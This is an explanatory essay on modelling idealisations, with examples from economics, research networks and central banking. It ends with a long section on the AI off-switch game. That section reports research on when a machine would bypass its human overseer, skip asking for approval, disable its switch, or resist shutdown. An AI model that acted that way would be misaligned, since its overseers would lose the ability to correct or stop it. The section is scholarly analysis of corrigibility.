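Whether a factor is negligible also depends on the available options. Suppose the government can tax each unit by h. For any h up to 80, ending the monopoly and imposing the tax changes welfare by (40 − h)²/2 compared with leaving the monopoly alone, which is never negative. A government certain to impose the right tax can therefore end the monopoly without first finding out whether h is above 20, although it will need to know h to set the tax.

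In the world oil market, for example, the OPEC cartel of oil-exporting countries keeps prices up by limiting production, which also limits carbon dioxide emissions. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) compares actual production from 1970 to 2021 with what a perfectly competitive market would have produced from the same oil fields. It estimates that market power kept almost 68 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere over that period, avoiding about $4.1 trillion of climate damage at $250 a tonne.

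This figure combines two opposite effects. Lower production avoided $5.6 trillion of damage. But OPEC also held back oil from cheap fields, which tend to be cleaner, so producers elsewhere used more expensive and dirtier ones. This caused $1.5 trillion of additional damage. An economist who looked only at the quantity of oil would have overestimated the benefit by more than a third.

Asker and colleagues compare the benefit with an earlier estimate that producing oil from the wrong fields had wasted $916 billion. The benefit is larger, but it is proportional to the value placed on a tonne of carbon dioxide and would equal $916 billion at about $56 a tonne. The true break-even value would be higher, since the $916 billion leaves out the loss to people who would have bought more oil at a lower price. Some of the emissions are also only delayed, because oil left in the ground can be extracted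 later.

The paper does not argue for OPEC. It leaves out the wealth that high prices transfer from consumers to oil-producing countries, and it calls for environmental policy to deal with climate change. A government that could tax carbon adequately would have much less reason to value the cartel's restrictions.

### Giving advice in a second-best world

One uncorrected problem can reverse the advice about another, and real economies depart from the ideal conditions in a great many ways. Lipsey's list includes taxes, pollution, missing markets, unequal information and firms that set their own prices, and he guesses that such departures affect close to 100 per cent of economic activities. Some critics took the theory to mean that a government must do nothing until somebody has worked out the best policy for the whole economy. That would rule out every piecemeal reform, because nobody has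 a model that contains even most of these problems.

Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, rejects this reading. He and Lancaster meant their result to be purely negative. They argued that meeting an ideal condition in one market is not a reliable way to improve welfare when other markets don't meet theirs. They did not claim that improvements are impossible or that only a complete solution will do. Lipsey writes that he would never have given policy advice to anyone if he had believed that.

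The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when the side effects are unknown, a government should follow the ideal rule, because moving away from it lowers expected welfare. Suppose the best output is equally likely to be 10 units above or 10 units below output under the rule, and that welfare falls by half the square of the distance from the best output. The loss under the rule is then 50. Moving 4 units in the right direction reduces the loss to 18, a gain of 32, but moving 4 units in the wrong direction increases it to 98, a further loss of 48. Since both outcomes are equally likely, the move would lower expected welfare by 8.

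Lipsey accepts the calculation but points out that it favours leaving a market as it is. It supports the ideal rule only if the market already follows that rule, and most markets don't. The calculation therefore gives a government no reason to move a market to the ideal position when it has no idea whether this will help.

The government usually has some idea of a policy's effects. Ng thinks it should tax a smoky factory even if it cannot trace every effect on the rest of the economy. Lipsey agrees, because everyone knows that smoke is harmful and that there should be less of it. This argument needs qualifying if the factory is a monopoly. In the example above, a tax equal to the harm raises welfare only if h is well above 30, because the monopolist already restricts its output. But the government can check for this by finding out whether the factory has competitors and roughly how harmful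 the smoke is, without modelling the whole economy.

In practice economists usually ask narrower questions than how to maximise the welfare of a whole society, such as how to cut emissions by a given amount most cheaply or whether a bridge is worth its cost. Lipsey gives the example of Ontario Hydro, an electricity company that for years charged the average cost of its power. Power from new plants cost more than this average, and customers would not have paid that much for it, but the company built new plants whenever demand exceeded supply at the average price. An economist can identify this waste without knowing how efficient the rest of the Canadian economy is.

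Where side effects are likely to matter, economists estimate the most important ones. In cost-benefit analysis they use shadow prices, which correct market prices for known distortions. In the pollution example, an analyst could value each unit at what buyers would pay, then subtract the production cost of 20 and the harm h. Lipsey thinks economists have used this method widely and successfully, but that it always takes judgement because no analysis includes every distortion.

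Economists disagree about how much of the economy such an analysis has to cover. Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that a small policy change affects only a few markets with significant distortions, so the analysis is manageable. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston looked for conditions under which one part of the economy could be treated separately from the rest. Lipsey accepts that there is no second-best problem between markets that don't affect each other, but he knows of few cases where markets have been shown to be independent in this way. He thinks economists need evidence in each case that the effects on other markets are small.

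The article *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* objects that second-best theory is only of theoretical interest and cannot help with public issues. A government cannot learn from the theorem alone which interactions are large. But once somebody suspects a particular interaction, economists can often estimate its size, as the work on OPEC shows.

The theorem also helps counter advice that ignores an obvious interaction. Lipsey describes economists who tell a developing country to abolish its sugar subsidies because they distort the market. If the United States keeps subsidising its own sugar, the country may lose its whole industry to American producers, and its former sugar workers may remain unemployed. An adviser could foresee this by asking which other governments subsidise sugar and whether the workers could find other jobs.

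## Checking whether a neglected factor matters

Asking a single question can be enough to uncover an omitted factor, as with the American sugar subsidies. Finding out how much the factor changes a result usually takes more work. Researchers can add the factor to the model and recalculate (deidealisation), or check whether the result still follows from different assumptions (robustness analysis).

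### Putting back what the model leaves out

In Nowak's concretisation, scientists start with a simplified model and add back the factors it leaves out, one at a time. Suppose a city wants to know how much a $10 daily charge would raise at a free car park that 1,000 cars use each day. In the simplest model, the charge deters nobody and everybody pays, so the predicted revenue is $10,000 a day. If the charge deters 200 drivers, the prediction falls to $8,000. If 5 per cent of the remaining drivers don't pay, it falls to $7,600.

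Nobody can remove every condition this way. On Nowak's account, scientists usually finish by approximation. They drop all the remaining conditions at once and, if the error is below some threshold, treat it as the joint influence of the factors they had neglected. The city might set the threshold at $300. If the car park takes in $7,450 a day, officials can attribute the missing $150 to refunds and broken machines. If it takes in $6,900, they have left out something important. This tests the neglected factors jointly, but the city can do it only after introducing the charge, when it has a real figure to compare with the prediction.

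The philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguishes idealisations partly by whether modellers intend to remove them. In Galilean idealisation, modellers simplify a problem so that they can solve it, and intend to correct the simplification later. (Cartwright and Reiss use "Galilean" in a different sense.) In minimalist idealisation, modellers permanently leave out all but the core causes of a phenomenon, because more detail would not improve the explanation.

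Either kind of idealisation can cause trouble for a policymaker. The philosopher Robert Batterman finds it paradoxical to justify a Galilean idealisation by saying that someone will eventually remove it. A government may also have to act before anyone does. A minimalist model needs no later correction, but a detail that adds nothing to an explanation can still matter to a decision. The $10 charge explains why fewer cars use the car park, whether or not some drivers evade it, but the city treasurer needs to know about the evasion.

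Lawrence Sklar, a philosopher of physics, calls an idealisation controllable if theory shows how, and by how much, the real system will differ from the model. For instance, the usual formula for a pendulum's period assumes very small swings. Physicists can calculate that a swing of 20 degrees to each side takes about 0.8 per cent longer than the formula predicts, so a clock built on it would lose about 11 minutes a day. An idealisation is uncontrollable if no theory supplies such a correction, as with the assumption of perfectly rational bidders in the spectrum auction models.

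### Why idealisation cannot simply be reversed

All these distinctions depend on whether we can or should remove an idealisation, but Knuuttila and Morgan point out that philosophers have paid little attention to how this works in practice. They argue that removing one seldom means undoing the steps that introduced it.

One reason is that factors depend on each other. Suppose 100 of the 200 drivers deterred by the parking charge realise that they can evade it, and come back. Revenue is still $7,600, but 900 cars now use the car park instead of 800. If the city also wanted to reduce traffic, adding evasion to the model halves the reduction that officials thought they had already calculated, from 200 cars to 100.

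Some assumptions also keep a model workable. In one well-known economic model, people work and save in the first period of their lives and live on their savings in the second. Adding childhood as a third period would make the model more realistic but harder to handle. Other assumptions have no obvious realistic replacement. If an economist describes people's beliefs about prices with a smooth probability curve, it is unclear how to make that description more realistic, because people may not form beliefs using probabilities at all.

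Finally, as Sugden also observed, many modellers start with a simple model, so they have no realistic picture to go back to. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an idealised consumer with perfect knowledge of the present and the future. Making this consumer realistic takes more than adding some ignorance. Knight distinguished risk, to which people can attach probabilities, from uncertainty, to which they cannot, and he later said that the idealised person was a slot machine with no intelligence. A realistic consumer would therefore need the ability to reason, which is much harder to add than an error in a forecast.

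Knuuttila and Morgan replace the idea of reversal with four processes, which they call concretising, reformulating, recomposing and situating. Their main example is how economists turned utility into a measure that health services can use. Utility is the value a person gets from something, such as a box of chocolates or a replacement limb, and nobody can observe it directly.

Concretising means giving an abstract concept definite content. For medical decisions, economists made utility concrete as the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They rate a patient's health from 0 (death) to 1 (full health) and multiply the rating by the number of years the patient spends in that state. A treatment that gives a dying patient four more years at 0.5 produces 2 QALYs. So does one that raises another patient's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years. Economists also have to decide whether the ratings should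 reflect what patients prefer or what they need.

Reformulating means putting the model into a form that people can work with. Here it includes choosing a scale with equal steps, where a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as much as a rise from 0.7 to 0.9, so that administrators can compare different treatments. Knuuttila and Morgan doubt that equal steps make sense near the ends of the scale.

Recomposing means adding causes that the model left out. Patients' ratings vary with their age, nationality and family circumstances, among other things, and these factors may influence each other. Economists can estimate the factors' effects statistically and examine the residuals, which are the differences between patients that the included factors do not explain. Large residuals suggest that something is missing but do not show what it is.

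Situating means fitting the model to a particular decision. A health service needs ratings from its own patients and the costs of treating them. Suppose that in another country, the first group of patients rate their extra four years at 0.7, and the second group's health rises only from 0.7 to 0.8. The treatments there produce 2.8 QALYs and 1 QALY respectively, so a service that used the original ratings would wrongly judge them equally good.

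None of this reverses an idealisation, since nobody derived the concept of utility by simplifying QALYs. Each step also adds an assumption that somebody has to check, such as that the scale's intervals are equal. This is a good reason not to expect a complete correction of any model, but a weaker objection to checking a single factor for a single decision. The city can learn that evasion costs it about $400 a day without a full theory of parking, and it only has to know whether the loss is large enough to change its plans.

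### Deriving the result again

Modellers who cannot replace a false assumption with a true one may still be able to replace it with a different false one and see whether the result changes. The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that when several models with different assumptions lead to similar results, the shared result depends relatively little on the details of any one model. Akerlof's result fails this check, because the market does not collapse if buyers value cars highly enough.

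The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended this method for economics in 2010. According to *Multi-Model Reasoning in Economics* (Jhun 2023), they hold that agreement between models is evidence that a result is not an artefact of particular idealising assumptions. This is a weaker claim than saying the result is true of the world.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that the models usually share other assumptions, which nobody has varied. Suppose that each of five models has a 20 per cent chance of supporting a false conclusion because of its own simplifications. If these chances are independent, all five will support it in only about one in 3,000 cases. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that an assumption they all share produces the conclusion, all five will support it in at least 10 per cent of cases, and adding more models with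 the same assumption would not lower that minimum.

Schelling's model of segregation illustrates the objection. The philosopher Dunja Šešelja, commenting on Rubin's *Should we use idealized models in policymaking?*, notes that the model's result holds under many changes to the numbers and to the residents' preferences. But all these versions leave out institutional racism, which may be what causes segregation in a given city. Šešelja therefore wants researchers to use what they know about the real case to choose which changes to test, and to compare the results with observations.

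Climate scientists do something similar. Wüthrich (2017), in *Robustness, Evidence, and Uncertainty*, quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's judgement that monsoons are likely to strengthen this century. The panel cited the agreement between its models and their improving ability to reproduce features of the monsoon. That ability gives some protection against a shared mistake, since a seriously wrong assumption would often make the models fit past climate poorly too. Wüthrich argues that agreement can be informative even when the available models do not cover every relevant possibility.

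A failed check is easier to interpret than a passed one. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a model often summarised as "diversity trumps ability", and people have used it to support policies that favour diverse groups over experts. Later researchers represented expertise more realistically and found that the result need not hold. Without testing every other assumption, they showed that the conclusion depended on how the original model represented expertise.

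### The Zollman effect

Zollman (2007) found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that a group of scientists can sometimes do better if its members know less about each other's work. This runs against normal practice, in which scientists share their results because they expect more evidence to lead to better conclusions.

In Zollman's introductory example, four medical researchers are considering a new treatment. They put the probability that it is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment that seems more promising, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both get a mildly discouraging result that has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

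If all four share their results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and everyone now prefers the old treatment. They already understand that treatment well, so they learn nothing about the new one from further work on it, and they abandon the better treatment for good. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one of the results, that researcher's probability would have been 0.56, and the tests would have continued and might have corrected the mistake.

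Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The old treatment works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, but the researchers in the model don't know whether the new one's rate is 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each starts with a random level of confidence that the new treatment is better. In every round, each researcher tries the treatment they think is better 1,000 times, then updates their confidence using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. A run ends when everybody has given up the new treatment or everybody is more than 99.99 per cent sure that it is better.

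Zollman compared communication networks in groups of up to about ten researchers, with 10,000 runs for each size. The "cycle", a ring in which each researcher hears only from two neighbours, reached the truth more often than the "complete" network, in which everyone hears from everyone, but took longer. Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six researchers and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck misleads only a few people, so others keep testing, but good results also spread more slowly.

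Zollman wrote that the size of the difference between the treatments did not change the ranking of the networks. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) checked this over a wider range. It varied the new treatment's success rate from 50.1 to 70 per cent, the group size from 4 to 100 researchers, and the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting.

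With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points once the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. This is because misleading results become rarer as the success rate rises. A set of 1,000 trials points the wrong way about 46 per cent of the time if the success rate is 50.1 per cent, 25 per cent of the time if it is 51 per cent, and 5 per cent of the time if it is 52.5 per cent.

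The advantage also shrinks in large groups, which collect more data, while the delay grows. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1 per cent, the complete network found the truth in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in all of them. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. If a round lasted a month, the cycle would need about 165 years to gain less than one percentage point in reliability. Smaller batches of data made the cycle's advantage larger.

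Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better in these simulations, so the cycle may always have a tiny advantage. But changing how the researchers behave can reverse the ranking. In a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option that looks worse. The cycle still does better when they do this 5 per cent of the time, but the complete network does better when they do it 35 per cent of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences shrink as the better option becomes easier to recognise.

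### What advice about research survives

Zollman concluded that when accuracy matters above all else, we should prefer communities of more isolated scientists. In a preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version is more careful and reduces confidence in the effect "to some degree", because nobody knows which real communities resemble which settings of the model.

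The more careful version is right, because the effect can be absent from most of the parameter range and still occur in many real fields. Researchers often work in small teams, with little data, on treatments that hardly differ. But the case for isolating researchers is weak even in those fields. When the treatments differ by 0.1 percentage points, choosing the wrong one means one fewer success per 1,000 patients. Those losses add up for a common drug, but so do the losses from waiting for the right answer.

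Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies. Some researchers should keep investigating both options even when one looks worse, or a field should require a minimum amount of data before it drops a theory. In the four-person example, requiring a second round of tests for the new treatment would keep it under consideration without hiding any results. In all the models they discuss, a community needs some temporary diversity of opinion. A research funder can act on this by paying a few teams to continue with an unpopular approach, while everybody publishes as usual.

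Rubin draws a different lesson, using Zollman's model as a counterexample to the claim that more communication always leads to better beliefs. One credible case is enough to refute that claim, so it matters little that the parameter range is narrow. The counterexample is a reason to look for side effects before promoting communication everywhere, but it does not identify the best network. For example, in a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, more connections are better when some researchers are trying to push the community towards their own view. Zollman (2025) likewise reports that research in this field has found no simple relationship between network structure and belief.

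Experiments offer some support for the original effect seen in the simulations. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Winter Mason and others in which people searched for high payoffs, and less-connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult. But a funder would still need evidence that its field resembles such a search.

### How the Bank of England handles what its model omits

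A central bank has to set interest rates every few weeks and cannot wait for a complete model. Since 2011 the Bank of England has used COMPASS as its main model. In it, households and firms plan ahead, prices and wages adjust slowly, and unexpected events ("shocks") disturb the economy. Jhun explains that the Bank deliberately kept the model simple, with 15 observable variables, so that staff could see its faults and explain it to the committee that sets rates. The original version had no banks, no energy sector and only one interest rate.

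The Bank therefore keeps more than fifty other models alongside COMPASS. Some represent influences that COMPASS omits, some forecast additional variables, and some provide alternative forecasts of the variables it already covers. Jhun describes how economists used one of these models, by Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi, to work out the effects of trouble in the banking system.

They first simulated losses at banks in the Gertler–Karadi model. The losses widen the gap between the Bank's official interest rate and the rate that households and firms pay, so people borrow and spend less. COMPASS could not represent this gap, so the economists used its "risk premium", which raises the cost of borrowing, as a stand-in. A computer program calculated how large the premium had to be to reproduce the fall in spending. For example, if bank losses cut spending by 1 per cent in the Gertler–Karadi model,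 and each percentage point of risk premium cut it by 0.5 per cent in COMPASS, the economists would enter a premium of two percentage points.

COMPASS could now behave as if it had a banking sector without containing one. Jhun argues that this shows how economists can make a model more useful without making it more realistic in the usual sense. The method is quick and keeps the main model simple, but it relies on expert judgement to choose the stand-in. The imported figure can also go out of date within the same exercise. If the economists next simulate a cut in interest rates, the premium stays at two points, even if the cut would have strengthened the banks and lowered the premium. They would have to recalculate it in the other model.

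Auxiliary models can also share the main model's faults. Gertler and Karadi's model belongs to the same theoretical family as COMPASS. David Hendry and John Muellbauer argued in 2018 that gaps in the Bank's whole set of models had prevented it from correcting the omissions in COMPASS. For instance, they criticised models like COMPASS for treating pension wealth as if people could spend it as easily as cash. A model of a different type gives a more independent check. The Bank also uses one of these, a statistical model of eight British and global variables described in *A structural VAR model for the UK economy* (Brignone and Piffer, 2025).

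The surge in inflation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the arrangement. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and advised it to replace or at least thoroughly revamp COMPASS, according to King's College London's *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process*. He also criticised COMPASS's assumption that people's inflation expectations always return to the 2 per cent target, according to MNI's *BOE Models Can Ditch 2% Inflation Expectations*.

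Bernanke wanted staff to pick out forecast errors that did not come from surprises in the inputs, such as energy prices. The Bank published its first such analysis in the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the rate-setting committee, stresses that energy prices and other global factors explain much of the error when inflation was at its peak. But the newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026) reports that inflation also exceeded the Bank's two-year forecasts by about two percentage points for reasons other than energy prices. The models had underestimated how much high inflation would raise people's expectations and, as a result, their wage demands. Wages rose about three points more than the Bank expected. Better energy forecasts would have corrected the error caused by energy prices, but not the one caused by underestimating expectations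 and wages.

The Bank has since built an energy sector into COMPASS itself, as it describes in *The inaugural Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum*. It now also publishes papers on its models and invites outside experts to criticise them. In April 2026 it published several scenarios, each with its own assumptions, instead of a central forecast. The committee still had to judge which were likely enough to act on.

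## The off-switch game: one theorem under changing assumptions

A machine that pursues a goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that has a reason to leave its switch alone. The proof takes only a few lines. Over the next ten years, other researchers changed its assumptions one or two at a time, so it is fairly clear which assumptions the result depends on.

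### The original result

In the game, a machine considers an action whose value to a human is U, which may be negative. It can act at once, which gives the human U. It can switch itself off, which gives the human 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. The human knows U, while the machine has only a probability for each possible value and tries to maximise the human's payoff.

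A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the machine off. Waiting therefore yields either U or 0, whichever is larger, and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0. Waiting is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

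Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad.

The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If lightning cut the machine's power half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield only 1 on average instead of 2, and the machine would do better to act. A year earlier, Nate Soares and colleagues had posed the shutdown problem without this source of information. By adjusting a machine's goals, they could at best make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

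### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4, the probability that the machine would be wrong to act. When gains and losses are equally large, the machine waits only if the human is less likely to make a mistake than the machine acting alone. A machine that is 95 per cent sure the action is good will bypass a human who errs more than 5 per cent of the time, and a machine that is completely sure will bypass a human who errs at all.

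This can be what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also analysed a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. For example, someone who errs 12 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake might err 45 per cent of the time when only one point is. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

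σ²s − |μ|c.

Here s measures how sharply the human's probability of approving rises with U, and c is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty, and the second is the loss that waiting would cause if the human overruled the machine at random.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the normal distribution and this particular pattern of mistakes. They showed that the machine's best choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. (The theorem as printed contains a wrong probability, but the last line of its proof is correct.)

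Waiting is therefore better than acting if the human prevents more harm by blocking bad actions than the benefit lost by blocking good ones. In the example, a human who blocks every bad action and 70 per cent of the good ones prevents an average loss of 4 but gives up a gain of 4.2, so the machine acts alone. If the human approves everything, no harm is prevented and no benefit is lost, so waiting is exactly as good as acting. As long as acting is better than switching off, the machine has a reason to bypass the human only if the human blocks some good actions.

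If the machine's probabilities are right, bypassing the human is also better for the human on average. With e at 0.45, acting yields 2 and waiting yields 1.5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that a machine acting on the preferences it infers can serve an imperfectly rational human better than one that simply obeys.

### Learning what the human wants

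In the 2016 game, the machine starts with probabilities for U. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a step in which the machine forms these probabilities. The human first sends the machine a list of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The machine estimates the human's tastes from this list, then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or ask.

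The human in this version is boundedly rational and may choose at random between recipes that are hard to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues prefer this to Wängberg and colleagues' approach, in which an irrational human tries to get the worst outcome. The difference doesn't affect the earlier calculation, because with only two options any mistake is also the worst choice. Benavoli and colleagues proved that waiting is optimal for a machine facing a boundedly rational human only if the machine is uncertain about what the human wants, though uncertainty may not be enough.

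They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three methods that represented uncertainty led the machine to defer in some cases. Their results differed little, although some needed much less computation.

People may also find two options incomparable, for instance when one recipe is tastier and the other healthier. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a sequel by the same three researchers, points out that people who rate chatbot answers usually have to pick a winner. Someone who has to choose between incomparable answers may choose differently the next time. The machine would then mistake a sensible person for an unreliable one, overestimate e, and possibly stop asking.

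### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

All these calculations assume that the machine's probabilities are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if a programming error makes them wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that it has to infer.)

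In Carey's game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. One machine in ten has a plus sign where a minus sign should be, and calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. This machine is very uncertain about the action's value, U, but both values it considers possible are positive, so nothing the human does can change its decision. In 5 per cent of all games, a machine with this error takes the risky action when U is actually −50. These games lower the human's average score by 2.5 points, which the other games can't make up because no outcome is worth more than 2.

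*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that deference can also fail without a programming error. Suppose a machine can book a hotel for Alice at once, or ask her first and book only if she approves. It treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, but only 40.5 − 41e if her answer misleads the machine with probability e. The machine therefore books without asking if e is above about 1.2 per cent. Alice's answer could mislead it because the machine mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

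The threshold is so low because an unwanted booking costs Alice only 5 points on average. If it cost her 300 points, booking at once would be worth 10.5 and asking would be worth 40.5 − 70.5e. The machine would then ask unless her error rate e exceeded about 43 per cent. So a machine that recognises a potential disaster can have a strong reason to ask even a fairly unreliable human.

Neth's more serious objection is that the machine may not recognise the disaster. The off-switch game was appealing partly because designers would not have to write down human values correctly, since the machine would defer anyway. Once humans can mislead the machine, whether it defers depends on the probabilities it starts with, which are presumably just as hard to get right.

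Neth also questions whether the machine would reason as the theorem requires. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally avoid information, because information can mislead. Exact updating of probabilities takes too much computation in general, so real machines could only approximate it. The guarantee therefore depends on strong assumptions that may hold for few real machines, and it is lost if the assumptions are weakened to cover many.

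### When human and machine know different things

The human in the original game knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption and found that a machine may bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their main example, a machine has some code that is supposed to delete files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the machine knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

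| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. The human's best rule is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the machine runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The human still allows new code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

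This works because the human can now infer from the machine's waiting that the code is new. If the machine could report the type of code, it could always wait and the payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the human has all the relevant information that the machine has, or if the machine can pass on everything it has observed.

Partial improvements can have the opposite effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the machine always asks before acting. Letting the human see the whole number raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but only if the machine stops asking about one of the two types of code. Allowing the machine to send a few more messages can also make it ask less often. The human's payoff, as defined in the model, does not fall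 in any of these cases. But Garber and colleagues warn that this payoff may leave out things people care about, so maximising it by avoiding shutdown may still be a concern.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which a robot does harm the human by asking too little. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. The grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, which happens 30 per cent of the time. Only the robot can tell whether the shelf is damaged. The operator expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so a robot that foresees her answer does not ask, and it makes the grab even when it knows the shelf will collapse.

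The failure disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged. The robot is unsure of the operator's priorities and puts the chance that she would want to stop a dangerous grab at one half. When the shelf is damaged, asking therefore prevents an average loss of 420 points but itself takes away 100. Since 70 per cent of grabs are safe, the net gain averages 96 points over all grabs. The robot and the operator want the same outcome throughout, but the operator also has to know what a request means.

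### What kind of assumption each one is

Musgrave's categories of negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions, and the later category of tractability assumptions, help show what each extension did to the original theorem.

| Assumption | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The machine aims at the human's payoff | Domain | The proof covers only such machines, and a sign error is enough to put a machine outside the domain |
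| The human is rational | Heuristic | The 2016 paper drops it after the first theorem |
| Beliefs are normally distributed | Tractability | It gave a simple formula, and Wängberg and colleagues later did without it |
| Both sides know the game and the starting probabilities | Mainly tractability | It lets each side work out what the other will do |
| The human knows what the machine knows | First heuristic, now domain | Garber and colleagues proved that always waiting is optimal where it holds, and gave cases where it fails |
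| Asking is free | Negligibility | In the first example, waiting remains best if asking costs less than 4 points |

The first row matters most to anyone applying the theorem. A designer has to establish that a particular machine aims at what people want, and calculations within the game can't help establish this. The assumption of shared starting probabilities is also doubtful in practice, as Benavoli and colleagues admit.

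The 2016 game also has only one round and one machine, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated as a starting point. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the partially observable version to many rounds. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) adds more agents and finds deference only in particular cases.

Theorems that predict resistance to shutdown also depend on their assumptions. In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved that, under six conditions, a machine that prefers what happens if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that in the theorem, nobody has yet asked the machine to shut down. Such a request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and could change which outcome the machine prefers. To conclude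 that machines would resist even an urgent request, one must also assume that they would misunderstand it or care little about what people want. That may be true of some machines, but it needs separate support.

### What a designer can still use

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a simple model of many complicated situations. They acknowledged that some simplifications could matter. For example, they pointed out that a machine with another way to learn U might disable its switch, learn U, and then decide. In the first example, if the human errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting yields 5, while learning U perfectly from another source would yield 6.

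"The Off-Switch Game" claims that its core insight generalises, and that machines should be uncertain about the quality of their actions. The claim has held up well as a statement about the direction of uncertainty's effect. Under several models of human error, uncertainty can give a machine a reason to ask people what they want, while a machine that is certain gains nothing by asking. However, these models all assume that the machine is trying to help, so their agreement is not evidence about machines that are not. The stronger conclusion, that an uncertain machine will always defer, fails under quite small changes to the game.

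Designers therefore have good reason to build machines that represent their uncertainty instead of acting on a single best estimate. Exaggerating that uncertainty to make a machine more obedient also makes it worse at choosing what to propose. In the 2016 simulations, the human did best when the machine's uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating it did more harm when more actions were available. The later papers add some measures with smaller drawbacks, such as letting people say that they cannot compare two options and making sure that supervisors know what it means when the machine asks.

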